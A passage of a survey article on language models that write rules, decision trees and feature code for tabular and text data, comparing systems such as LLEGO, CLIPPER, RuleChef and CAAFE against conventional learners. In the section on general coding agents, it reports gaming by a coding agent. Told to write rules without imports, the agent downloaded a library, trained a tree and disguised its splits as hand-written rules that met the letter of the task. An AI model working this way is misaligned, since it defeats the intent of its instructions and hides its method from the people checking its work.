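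Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these experiments. They prove that a simplified form of gradient training needs a number of examples that grows as √N / 2^b, where N is the number of possible rules and b is the number of bits in each gradient value. For the secret positions, √N is about 4.2 million, so with 16-bit gradients the formula gives about 63 examples, up to a constant factor. It therefore cannot explain why 100,000 examples were not enough.

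The result depends heavily on the model's ability to run code as it works. Without it, GPT-5 solved only one task perfectly, and most programs from open models performed near chance. The programs' advantage also depends partly on the choice of tasks, which all have exact rules, many of them from textbooks. A few lines of Python can solve even the SHA-256 task by calling the standard hash function and counting the ones, but no method learned to do this because the examples give no hint that SHA-256 is involved. A short program can therefore exist but be so unlikely a guess that the procedure never finds it.

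On five ordinary tabular data sets, again with 200 examples, the chosen program beat every baseline on one and trailed the best baseline by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the other four. Singhal and colleagues do not propose the method as a general replacement for deep learning, and they expect it to have more trouble as the right program gets longer or less familiar to the language model.

### Many good models, one of them simple

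Rudin expects simple models to do well even on problems where nobody expects an exact rule, such as predicting which borrowers will repay a loan. Her reason is that when the data allow many models that are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. The statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many about equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

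Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the argument precise. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is within a margin θ of the best. Their theorem about it has three premises:

1. The Rashomon set is large, with many good models that differ substantially from one another.
2. For every good model, some model in a simpler class gives nearly the same outputs.
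3. The loss is smooth, so models with nearly the same outputs have nearly the same loss.

The set therefore contains several simple models, and a larger set contains more of them. Suppose a neural network gets 20 percent of loan decisions wrong, and a list of five rules disagrees with it on 2 percent of cases. The list is then wrong on at most 22 percent. The argument depends on whether such a list exists.

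Noise is the usual reason for a large Rashomon set, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). For example, if many borrowers default because of illnesses that the data doesn't record, even the best possible model is far from perfect, and many different models are nearly as accurate.

Semenova and colleagues also consider an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1 percent of 100,000 models are good, a sample of 526 contains a good one with more than 99 percent probability. Real proportions are far smaller. On 38 tabular data sets, they estimated the share of decision trees seven levels deep that came within 5 points of the best error. Even the shares they count as large were around 10⁻³⁹, so a random simple class would need more than 10³⁹ models to be likely to contain a good one. The argument therefore depends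 on how well simple models approximate complex ones, and little on the number of good models.

The experiments do give some support. On the data sets with the largest shares, logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines all had training scores within about 5 points of each other. The simpler models also generalized well to new data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) draws from this the rule of thumb that if several different algorithms score about the same, a simple model with similar accuracy is more likely to exist. This check takes little compute and can be run before a program search. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a competition whose organisers believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on their data, and reports that such models do exist.

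Semenova and colleagues concede that nobody can check whether the models with low true error include a simple one, since true error depends on unseen cases. They describe their correlations as evidence, not proof. In the theorems, "simple" means only that a model belongs to a smaller or less flexible class. A polynomial of lower degree qualifies, and so might a rule list too long for a person to simulate, an objection Lipton raised earlier. Proving that a simple model exists also doesn't show how to find it, and Rudin allows that such models may be hard to find through optimization. Asking a language model to propose programs is another way to search, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will succeed.

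### Tasks with no known short program

A colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of about 150,000 numbers. Moving a cat slightly to the left in the photograph changes most of them but not the correct label. No known short program works directly on these numbers and tells cats from dogs as accurately as a neural network does. The Occam bound would still make a short program's training accuracy a reliable estimate of its accuracy on new images, but that accuracy would be poor. Propose-and-check is unlikely to find a good program if the language model almost never proposes one.

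Many different networks recognise images about equally well, so the Rashomon set for such a task may be large, but there is no known simple model close to any of them. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* warns that the decision trees it used to measure Rashomon sets may not suit image data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites interpretable vision models that match unconstrained ones, including some that classify an image by comparing it with earlier cases, but these are neural networks too.

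## Benchmark tests of rules and decision trees written by language models

A simple, accurate model of a table of data can be hard to find even when one exists. Finding the best decision tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method's running time stays manageable as the problem grows. CART, the standard algorithm, is therefore greedy and never goes back to revise a split. Exact algorithms search every tree up to a given depth, but their running time grows exponentially.

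None of these algorithms uses the meanings of the columns. CART would treat "glucose" and "patient number" alike, while a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about diabetes. Most of the experiments below test whether this background knowledge leads to better programs.

### Trees from column names alone

*Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) asks a language model for a whole decision tree in one prompt. The prompt shows a finished tree that identifies iris species by petal width, then lists the columns of a new problem and a maximum depth. The model writes the new tree without seeing any rows of data.

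Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, build a decision tree by asking a language model small questions. For each column, the model proposes a split, such as "glucose above 140", and estimates the probability of diabetes on each side. Ordinary code then computes each side's Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. It is 0 if every case has the same label and 0.5 if two classes are equally common.

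If the model estimates an 85 percent chance of diabetes above 140 and a 20 percent chance for everyone else, the impurities are 1 − (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.255 and 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. The code takes their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is 0.28 here. It chooses the column with the lowest result and repeats the process inside each branch until one class has a probability of 0.9 or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

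CART weights the two sides of a split by how many cases fall into each, which is impossible without data. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a split that makes one side 99 percent pure and leaves the other at 50–50 scores 0.04. That easily beats the glucose split, even if the pure side would contain only one patient in a thousand. Early in development, the model's estimates were also often so confident that the tree stopped after one node, so Carrasco and colleagues added instructions against overconfidence. They report that their trees beat other methods that use no data and are competitive with trees trained on data.

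### LLEGO: evolving a tree

Liu, Huynh and van der Schaar (2025), in *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution*, combine a language model's knowledge with training data. Their system, LLEGO, is a program search over decision trees. It starts with 25 trees that CART has grown, each on a random quarter of the training data, and writes them as nested dictionaries. Here is an invented one for loan applications, where 1 means a good risk and 0 a bad one:

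```python
{'savings': {
    '<= 500': {'duration': {
        '<= 24': {'value': 1},
        '> 24': {'value': 0}}},
    '> 500': {'value': 1}}}
```

This tree accepts everyone with savings above 500. It accepts other applicants only if they want to repay within 24 months.

For crossover, LLEGO draws four parent trees, favouring those with high scores, and lists them in the prompt with their scores. It then asks for a tree with a particular score that is slightly better than the best parent's:

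target = best + α × (best − worst)

In one prompt for a credit data set, the parent trees score 0.5882, 0.5930, 0.6162 and 0.6815. With α = 0.1, the target is 0.6815 + 0.1 × (0.6815 − 0.5882) = 0.6908. The prompt ends with this target, and the model writes a tree to match it. Liu and colleagues tried four values of α. The new trees improved as α rose from −0.25 to 0.1 but were worse at 0.25, probably because the target was too far from any score in the prompt.

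LLEGO's mutation step is meant to find unusual trees. It draws four parents at random, leaves out their scores, and asks the language model for more new trees than it needs. A tree's log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, measures how predictable the tree was. LLEGO picks among the candidates with weights proportional to exp(−log-probability / τ), which favours the less predictable ones. If two candidates have log-probabilities of −20 and −30, the second has a 73 percent chance of being picked first with τ = 10, the setting in the main experiments, and a 55 percent chance with τ = 50. In a test with 1,000 mutations of one tree, log-probability had a correlation of −0.85 with the number of edits between the new tree and its parent, so less probable trees did tend to differ more in structure.

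Each generation adds 25 trees from crossover and 25 from mutation. LLEGO scores them on the training data and keeps the best 25 of the old and new trees. After 25 generations, it returns the tree that scores highest on validation data.

### How accurate LLEGO's trees are

Liu and colleagues used 12 public data sets, seven for predicting one of two classes and five for predicting a number. All had at most 20 columns and 10,000 rows, and meaningful column names. They used 20 percent of each data set for training, 40 percent for validation and 40 percent for testing. The heart disease training set, for example, had 54 of the 270 patients. They kept the training share small because all the methods perform about equally well with enough training data.

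The test compared LLEGO with the greedy algorithms CART and C4.5, the exact algorithms GOSDT and DL8.5, and GATree, which evolves trees by random mutation and crossover. Every method had ten minutes per run, including tuning. LLEGO used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The table gives balanced accuracy for trees up to four levels deep, averaged over five runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so a tree that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent.

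| Task | CART | Best of the five rivals | LLEGO | LLEGO without names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast tumours | 94.5 | 94.5 | 95.1 | not reported |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 66.0 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Credit risk | 67.5 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 66.7 |
| Diabetes | 70.4 | 70.4 | 72.1 | 70.1 |
| Heart disease | 71.3 | 71.4 | 75.1 | 71.6 |
| Liver disease | 63.2 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| Vehicle type | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.9 | not reported |

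LLEGO had the highest average on all seven tasks, but several margins were tiny, and on most tasks its results varied from run to run by more than its lead over the next-best method. On average it beat CART by 1.7 points. With trees three levels deep, it came first on four of the seven tasks. On the five regression tasks, it had the lowest error on two at depth three and three at depth four, though CART and GATree were the only methods it could be compared with.

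The last column comes from a test for memorisation. Since GPT-3.5 may have seen these public data sets during training, Liu and colleagues removed the task description and replaced the column names with labels such as X_0. At depth four, this lowered LLEGO's average on the five tasks they tested from 69.9 to 67.9 percent, compared with 67.7 for CART. Most of LLEGO's lead over CART at that depth therefore depends on the description and names, although Liu and colleagues conclude that LLEGO performs similarly without them. They also tested LLEGO on two private medical data sets that GPT-3.5 had almost certainly not seen. It beat CART by 1.3 and 1.6 points and GATree by 0.4 on each, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

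LLEGO's trees also lost less accuracy between training and test data. At depth four, the relative drop was 4.3 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for CART. The trees have the same maximum depth, so the length of their code is unlikely to explain this difference. The reason may be that the model tends to propose splits that make sense, which are less often accidents of a small sample.

LLEGO's search takes much longer than CART. A LLEGO run took about 430 seconds on average, while the quickest method took about two thousandths of a second. GATree took 16 seconds with the same population and number of generations. Liu and colleagues also let GATree run for 773 seconds and test 19,200 trees, but LLEGO still did better on six of the seven classification tasks after testing 1,250 trees. This kind of search therefore makes most sense when each test takes a lot of computation, and testing a small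 decision tree on a few hundred rows takes almost none.

LLEGO's trees were the most accurate on the COMPAS data, but they were also unfair. Among people who were re-arrested, they flagged one racial group 31 percentage points more often than another, the largest gap for any method tested. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for this gap to the score, the gap fell to 16 points and accuracy fell by only 0.1. This required no change to the search itself, because LLEGO accepts any score that code can compute.

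### CLIPPER: one rule per round

CLIPPER, the system that Kumar and colleagues built, produces a weighted rule set. Its outer loop comes from SLIPPER, an algorithm that William Cohen, one of CLIPPER's developers, published with Yoram Singer in 1999. SLIPPER finds each rule by a greedy search over conditions such as "age above 30". CLIPPER replaces only this search, using a language model to write each rule, so comparing the two isolates the language model's contribution.

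In each round, CLIPPER draws 100 training rows, with more important rows more likely to appear. The model receives these rows with their labels and importances, plus a description of the columns, and writes one rule. The harness, the code that runs the loop, then uses all the training rows to calculate p and q, the total importance of the positive and negative cases that the rule covers.

Suppose p = 0.30 and q = 0.05. The rule's weight is

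½ ln(0.30 / 0.05) = ½ ln 6 ≈ 0.90

The harness multiplies the importance of the covered positive cases by e^−0.90, or 0.41, and that of the covered negative cases by e^0.90, or 2.45. The total importance of the positive cases falls from 0.30 to 0.12, and that of the negative cases rises from 0.05 to 0.12. The remaining cases keep their total of 0.65. The harness then divides every importance by the new sum, 0.895, so that they add up to 1. With the new importances, the rule does no better than chance, so the model would gain nothing by writing it again.

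The harness keeps a rule only if √p − √q exceeds the difference between √P and √Q, where P and Q are the total importances of all positive and all negative cases. Before the first round, CLIPPER sets a starting score that makes P and Q equal, so the difference is zero and the example rule passes with 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.32. After the reweighting, P is 0.36 and Q is 0.64, so the next rule must exceed 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it doesn't, the harness discards it and lowers the starting score by 0.29, which makes every case slightly less likely to count as positive.

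One version of CLIPPER lets the model check up to six conditions per rule against all the training rows before returning the rule. In a saved run on census data, where the task is to predict an income above $50,000, the model first tried "married with at least 13 years of education" and then added a working week of at least 40 hours. Next it tried a separate condition, capital gains above 7,000. Finally it returned to the marriage rule and added an age of at least 30, which reduced q from 0.021 to 0.016 and left p at 0.141. The harness accepted this rule, although the capital gains condition covered no negative cases and scored higher on the harness's own measure (0.32 against 0.25).

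### CLIPPER on tables

The eight tasks are to predict income, subscription to a bank's product, college attendance, re-arrest, repayment of a home-equity loan, stroke, loss of a telephone customer, and whether water is safe to drink. Kumar and colleagues set aside a quarter of each data set for testing and repeated most experiments on ten random training sets. They designed the prompts and tools using ten other data sets. Most averages exclude the college task because it has only 750 training rows. Always predicting the more common answer would be wrong about 28 percent of the time on the other seven tasks.

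When SLIPPER was also limited to 100 rows per round, CLIPPER had a lower error at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training rows, CLIPPER's error was 22.5 percent and SLIPPER's was 23.4 percent. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a language model writes better rules than a greedy search with the same information. However, SLIPPER can normally use all the rows, and its error then falls as the data grow. The table shows errors in percent, and its CLIPPER versions can check conditions against the full training set.

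| Method | 100 rows | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPPER | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CLIPPER, set covering | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| CLIPPER, whole rule set in one prompt | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| SLIPPER, all rows | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |

CLIPPER beats SLIPPER with a few hundred rows but not with more. Showing the model more rows did not help. On the development data, samples of 200 and 400 rows gave slightly higher errors than samples of 100, and Kumar and colleagues recorded counting mistakes when the samples were long. Giving the model statistics from the full data worked better. In the version with hints, the prompt includes the best single condition that SLIPPER's search found for each column. This version had lower error than SLIPPER at eight of nine sizes, and at 2,000 rows its error was 21.6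 percent against SLIPPER's 21.3. In this hybrid, the greedy search does the counting and the model decides which conditions belong together.

In set covering, the harness removes the cases that a rule covers before asking for the next one. This method does about as well as boosting, so the exact formula for the weights seems to matter little when a language model writes the rules. Asking for the complete rule set in one prompt does worse, and extra training data do not help. The comparison is a bit unfair to the single prompt, because it gets less computation and only the default answer is left if the harness rejects its one function. Changing the model mattered less, as six models, from an open one with nine billion parameters to Sonnet 5, came within 1.5 points of each other.

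The rule sets are short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version and the training size. But the versions with hints, which are more accurate on large training sets, also produce longer rule sets. At 2,000 rows they averaged 16 to 17 rules, compared with 9 for SLIPPER, and one version ranged from 1 rule to 74. Each rule can also contain several conditions, so a set of 74 weighted rules would be readable but, for most people, far from simulatable.

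### What the names contribute

Kumar and colleagues ran nearly the same test as Liu and colleagues. They replaced the names of the data sets, columns, classes and categories with meaningless codes and left the numbers unchanged. With 250 training rows, CLIPPER's average error on all eight tasks rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent. That was worse than SLIPPER, the algorithm it is based on, which doesn't use the names and had an error of 23.1 percent on the same tasks and training sizes. Similarly, LLEGO without names did no better than CART on most tasks. CLIPPER's error rose by 3.3 points for drinking water and 2.7 for telephone customers, but fell by 2.2 for college attendance, where the names may have misled the model.

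Given this result, the method should help most with small data sets whose columns describe things people have written about, and least with large data sets or columns of coded measurements.

### General coding agents

Kumar and colleagues asked coding agents to write readable classifiers from tables of data, with 250 rows and three runs per task. The agents could examine every row, write code and test their classifiers. OpenAI's Codex with the Sol model had an average error of 22.9 percent, and Claude Code with Opus 5 had 23.0 percent. CLIPPER's average error was 23.5 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model whose error was 26.8 percent in Google's own coding agent. A CLIPPER run cost about $0.04, compared with $0.39 to $1.02 for four of the larger agents.

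These figures come from later runs, in which Kumar and colleagues banned the use of existing learning algorithms. Their first instructions had asked for a short series of if-then rules and banned imports from the finished program. In 10 of 24 runs under those instructions, Sol downloaded a machine learning library. In one of them, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into if-then statements. The program met every written requirement, and its code didn't show that the rules came from a trained tree. Sol's average error on seven tasks rose from 20.7 percent in the first attempt to 22.9 percent when the instructions banned existing learning algorithms.

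The ban makes sense for an experiment on how well language models write rules, but someone who only wants an accurate program that people can read has no reason to impose it. For that purpose, the best result in these tests came from an agent that used a conventional algorithm and translated the output.

### The missing rivals

The tests of LLEGO compare it only with single decision trees, and those of CLIPPER only with interpretable learners. Neither set of tests includes XGBoost or LightGBM, which combine many boosted trees. Carrasco and colleagues note that these methods still set the standard on tabular data and often beat neural networks. The tests also omit TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables, which Singh and colleagues compare with their evolved regressors.

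The closest comparison with boosted trees is in CLIPPER's appendix, where Kumar and colleagues report results for two small ensembles. One consists of 15 boosted "stumps", trees with a single condition. The other, RuleFit, combines up to 30 rules taken from trees with a weighted sum of the columns. With 250 rows, the error on the eight tasks was 22.2 percent for RuleFit, 22.4 percent for the stumps and 22.5 percent for CLIPPER with hints. With 1,200 rows and seven tasks, the errors were 21.8, 21.7 and 21.7 percent, in the same order. The main chart comparing CLIPPER with established rule learners omits both ensembles.

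Fifteen one-condition trees are as easy to read as most of CLIPPER's rule sets, and an ordinary computer can fit them without a language model. The evidence that language models outperform the best simple learners on tabular data is therefore weak. Some of the tasks also leave little room for an advantage. On the stroke data, no method got below 4.9 percent error, which is the error rate of a program that never predicts a stroke.

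### Text

A greedy rule learner can test whether a message contains a word, but it has no information about which words are related. CLIPPER can write a pattern that covers "free", "winner" and "claim your prize" after seeing only one of them, so its lead is much larger on text than on tables. Kumar and colleagues tested it on two kinds of spam and three kinds of review. With 750 training examples, its average error was 14.8 percent, against 26.0 for SLIPPER and 21.3 for HS-Tree, a decision tree learner that was the best of the other baselines at that size. On spam text messages, the error was 2.0 percent for CLIPPER, 3.7 for SLIPPER and 6.1 for HS-Tree.

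Part of CLIPPER's lead could come from its access to the raw text, since SLIPPER had only a set of words. But when CLIPPER was limited to the same kind of word test, its average error was still only 16.4 percent. The model might also have memorised these old public data sets. On a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training, CLIPPER's lead was smaller, with an error of 6.9 percent against SLIPPER's 8.4.

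HS-Tree beat CLIPPER on YouTube spam with 750 examples, by 6.6 to 8.3 percent. In a harder task, the program reads a patient's notes and picks which of 55 medical calculators a doctor needs. With about 3,300 training notes, SLIPPER was right 30.9 percent of the time and CLIPPER 28.5 percent. None of these comparisons includes a neural text classifier, and an error of 25 percent on film reviews leaves plenty of room for one to do better.

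### RuleChef and the comparison with neural networks

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) compares rules written by a language model with neural networks. The system has the model write regexes from labelled examples. It groups the rules' mistakes by type, shows the model samples from each group, and asks for corrections. It keeps a correction only if it does not reduce the quality of the rules on development data that the model has not seen, or if it makes them more precise.

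The main task is to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Precision is the share of the marked text that really is personal information, and recall is the share of the personal information that a system finds. On 127 complete court decisions, the results were:

| System | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RuleChef, 22 rules | 73.8 | 71.9 |
| Longformer, trained on 1,013 decisions | 83.6 | 91.9 |
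| RoBERTa, not trained on this task | 44.1 | 90.6 |

Longformer and RoBERTa are neural networks. The trained one was much better than the rules on both measures, but it also learned from far more text, since RuleChef's 1,000 examples were passages of at most 600 characters. Recall matters most for anonymising documents, and the rules missed more than a quarter of what they should have found. But the rules were much faster in a separate test on short passages, taking 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with 190 for a neural network with 205 million parameters and about 1,500 for prompting a language model directly.

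The rules did well on dates, quantities and case numbers, which follow a format, and much worse on names, places and professions. Rules from a single prompt had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 74 on the first group and 7 on the second. Revising the rules without checking them on unseen data changed the scores to 63 and 38, while revising them with the check gave 84 and 44. This fits the distinction between tasks with and without a known short program, since a few characters of code can describe the format of a case number but no comparable code describes a surname.

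RuleChef also guards against rules that look good by luck. One rule for quantities was right on both of its matches in the development data, but it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03 and did very badly on the test data. RuleChef therefore ranks rules by the Wilson bound, a cautious lower estimate of their precision. At the usual 95 percent level, a rule that was right on 2 of 2 matches gets 0.34, and one that was right on 95 of 100 gets 0.89.

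Kumar and colleagues compared how well CLIPPER and RuleChef sort bank customers' questions into five types. CLIPPER had the lower error in all 50 runs. With 200 training questions, CLIPPER was wrong on 8.0 percent of questions and RuleChef on 39.7 percent, largely because RuleChef's rules gave no answer for about half of them. Kumar and colleagues developed CLIPPER, but they used RuleChef's published script and settings and ran both systems with the same language model.

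On the same data, replacing a language model with rules might reduce accuracy. Kovács and colleagues report that their model, prompted directly with each question, answered more than 98 percent of 200 test questions correctly. CLIPPER's best average was 92 percent. The two papers describe their test questions differently, so the gap is approximate.

RuleChef can gradually replace such a model. It records the questions the model answers, treats the answers as labels, and writes rules from them. The user can then apply only the rules that were precise enough on development data, and leave the remaining questions to the model. A rule that covers half the questions still avoids half the calls to the model. The rules also reproduce the model's mistakes, because no person has checked the labels.

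## Benchmark tests of feature code written by language models

Unlike the programs that LLEGO, CLIPPER and RuleChef produce, feature functions only add columns to a table, and an ordinary algorithm then learns from the enlarged table. Suppose a lender's table lists the size of each loan, the number of months to repay it and the borrower's monthly income. The share of income that goes on repayments may be what matters, but no column contains it.

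Data scientists write such columns by hand. Tools such as OpenFE and autofeat automate the work by trying many sums, ratios and other operations. Unlike a language model, these tools and CART cannot use the meanings of the columns.

### CAAFE, step by step

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced CAAFE, which prompted a run of similar systems. The user describes the data in a few sentences. CAAFE adds the name and type of each column, the percentage of missing values and ten random rows, and asks the language model for code that computes a useful new column. The code has to follow a template, with comments that name the feature and give a reason for it. For the lender's table, the model might write this (the example is invented):

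```python
# Feature: repayment_share
# Usefulness: people who owe a large part of their income
# each month are more likely to miss a payment.
# Input samples: 'amount': [3000, 12000], 'months': [12, 12], ...
df['repayment_share'] = df['amount'] / df['months'] / df['income']
```

Here is what the line does for five past borrowers:

| Borrower | Amount | Months | Monthly income | Outcome | New column |
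| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3,000 | 12 | 1,000 | repaid | 0.25 |
| B | 12,000 | 12 | 5,000 | repaid | 0.20 |
| C | 6,000 | 24 | 1,000 | repaid | 0.25 |
| D | 12,000 | 12 | 2,500 | defaulted | 0.40 |
| E | 6,000 | 12 | 1,000 | defaulted | 0.50 |

No threshold on the amount, the months or the income separates the two groups. For example, A, C and E all earn 1,000, but only E defaulted. A decision tree needs several splits to sort these five people using the original columns, but only one split, at 0.3, using the new column.

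CAAFE then tests the column on ten random splits of the training data into a part for fitting and a part for validation. For each split, it trains a classifier with and without the column and measures the change in accuracy and in ROC AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). CAAFE keeps the column if the average of the two changes is above zero. For example, it keeps a column that raises accuracy by 0.010 and lowers ROC AUC by 0.004, because the average is +0.003. The next request starts from the enlarged table, and there are ten requests in all. When the code crashes, the next prompt includes the error message. This happened in 52 of 700 attempts, and CAAFE recovered every time.

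This criterion is easy to meet, since a useless column that changes the scores only by chance could pass almost half the time. Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not use a statistical test.

### How large the gains are

The benchmark has 14 tabular datasets with up to 2,000 rows each. Hollmann and colleagues split each dataset in half for training and testing, and repeated this with five random splits. They let CAAFE choose its columns with TabPFN as the classifier, then gave the same columns to four other predictors. Two of these, Auto-sklearn 2 and AutoGluon, are automatic systems that train and combine many models. The table shows the average ROC AUC.

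| Predictor | Original columns | Best tool without a language model | CAAFE, GPT-3.5 | CAAFE, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.763 | 0.769 |
| Random forest | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.790 | 0.803 |
| Auto-sklearn 2 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| AutoGluon | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.812 |
| TabPFN | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.822 |

The gain with TabPFN, 0.024, is about as large as the difference between a random forest and a moderately worse model. But 77 percent of it comes from one table of final tic-tac-toe positions, where the task is to predict whether x has won. The description given to GPT-4 stated this, so the model could write code that looks for three in a row, and ROC AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.954. The next largest gain, 0.038, was on a table about which way a balance scale tips, where the description also explained how the data were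 made. In both tables, the label follows an exact rule that a few lines of code can express.

Without tic-tac-toe, the average gain in ROC AUC is 0.006, and the median over all 14 tables is 0.002. On most tables the results varied between splits by 0.01 to 0.04, but every method had the same splits, so the comparison is a little more reliable than that spread suggests. With GPT-4's columns, ROC AUC rose on 11 tables, fell on two and stayed the same on one, which would be unusual if the columns did nothing. So they probably help on ordinary tables, but very little. With GPT-3.5, only six tables improved.

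### What later systems changed

CAAFE improves a single table one step at a time, so it may never add two columns that help only in combination if the model proposes them in separate rounds. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 15 systems by how they search, what feedback they give the model and the form of the features.

FeatLLM (2024) has the language model write if-then conditions, and each condition becomes a column of ones and zeros. For the lender, a condition might be "repayments take more than 30 percent of income", which gives 1 for D and E and 0 for the rest. FeatLLM chooses rows for the prompt by grouping the cases by label and taking representatives from each group. It also generates several sets of conditions independently, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. The conditions are easy to read but lose detail, since a borrower whose repayments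 take 31 percent of income gets the same value as one whose repayments take 90 percent.

OCTree (2024) fits a small decision tree to the data and puts the text of the tree in the language model's next prompt, along with the best earlier features and their scores. The tree shows which columns matter and at which thresholds. If it splits on repayment share and then on the borrower's age, the model might try a feature that combines the two.

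*LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) applies FunSearch's loop to tables. Each candidate is a program that can add several columns at once, and its score is the validation performance of a predictor trained on the enlarged table. LLM-FE takes its islands and its formula for picking a cluster from FunSearch, but it groups programs by a single validation score, so two programs that add quite different columns can end up in the same cluster. The prompt includes the evaluation code and an instruction to write complex features, because language models tend to write simple ones.

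Abhyankar and colleagues report that LLM-FE consistently outperformed earlier methods, whether the predictor was XGBoost, TabPFN or an ordinary neural network. It is less clear whether evolutionary search explains the improvement. Their text says that programs are chosen at random, with high-scoring ones favoured, but their pseudocode takes the top few. Hao and colleagues say that LLM-FE always shows the model the best programs and does not really perform evolutionary search.

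### Too many simple features

*Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data* (Küken, Purucker and Hutter, 2024) compares the operations that language models choose with those that OpenFE finds by search. For each feature, the model picked one of 21 operations and applied it to one or two columns, rather than writing code. Ten operations were simple, such as adding or dividing, and the rest were more complex, such as GroupByThenMean, which could give each applicant the average income in their town. The experiment produced 27,000 features for 27 tables.

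GPT-4o-mini chose multiplication for 32 percent of its features. Five operations, four of them basic arithmetic, made up 94 percent of its choices. OpenFE's most common operation, which ranks a row within its group, accounted for only 13 percent, and OpenFE needed ten operations to reach 90 percent. When Küken and colleagues replaced the operations' names with numbers, the models' choices became much more even, so the preference comes from the meaning of the names, not their position in the prompt.

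They then trained LightGBM, a boosted tree method, with and without the new features. A feature was added to the table only if it had improved the cross-validated score.

| Source of the features | Tables improved, out of 27 | Average change in ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFE | 21 | +0.64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | +0.17% |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | +0.16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | −0.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | −1.16% |

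Features from the two larger models made predictions worse on average, and a few tables account for much of the loss. On a table of hand gestures, Gemini's features lowered ROC AUC from 0.888 to 0.781, a drop that seems too large to attribute to chance in the selection. Küken and colleagues found that no operation or type of operation dominated the extreme cases, so the simple features may not have caused the losses.

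The test is also hard on language models. It makes them choose from a list, and Küken and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the models fewer options than writing any Python code. Several of the tables, such as numerai28.6, have anonymous columns, so CAAFE lacks the knowledge it depends on. OpenFE may also have had an unfair advantage. *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?* (Schäfer, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tools that use the rows to be predicted, without their labels, when making features. If Küken and colleagues ran it that way, it had information that the language models lacked.

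Schäfer and colleagues reviewed 53 tools for automated feature engineering, most of which don't use a language model. Only 27 had public code, and 11 of those ran. (They write that 16 ran, but their detailed list shows that 16 failed.) CAAFE was one of the failures, although Hollmann and colleagues had released it as a Python package. None of the 27 tools lets the user limit both time and memory, which matters because feature engineering can use a great deal of memory.

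### LATTEArena

The published systems use different tables, predictors and language models, so their reported gains are not comparable. Hao and colleagues rebuilt the main ideas inside one framework, with the same checks and the same filter for weak columns, and tested 24 configurations. The rebuilt versions are stand-ins for the published systems. The FeatLLM version, for example, lacks the original's if-then conditions and combined models, and the LLM-FE version is missing from the main results because ten rounds were too few for it to get started.

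The main comparison uses nine classification and four regression datasets, all tabular. The language model was GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026. Hao and colleagues split each dataset 3:1:1 into training, validation and test data and repeated this six times. The search used a random forest to score the features on validation data. The table shows the average accuracy gain on the classification tasks, in percentage points.

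| Configuration | Closest published system | Validation, random forest | Test, random forest | Test, AutoGluon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search without a language model | autofeat | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| One reasoning chain, with history | CAAFE | 2.04 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| Decision-tree feedback | OCTree | 3.20 | 0.71 | −0.54 |
| Repeated refinement of a formula | FEBP | 3.55 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
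| Evolution of formulas | ELLM-FT | 3.23 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Most of the validation gain disappeared on test data, and more disappeared when a different predictor used the features. Some of the features suited only the small validation set and the random forest. On tables with more than 100,000 rows, the validation and test gains were almost the same.

Hao and colleagues conclude that the more elaborate searches do best on classification. This holds for the random forest, but the margins are small. The smallest table has 294 patients, so its test set has about 59, and classifying one more patient correctly raises accuracy by 1.7 points. With AutoGluon, autofeat had the largest average gain, ahead of all 22 language model configurations in the main results, 14 of which lowered accuracy. On the regression tasks, the best average improvement with AutoGluon was about 0.0001, from starting errors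 between 0.029 and 0.103.

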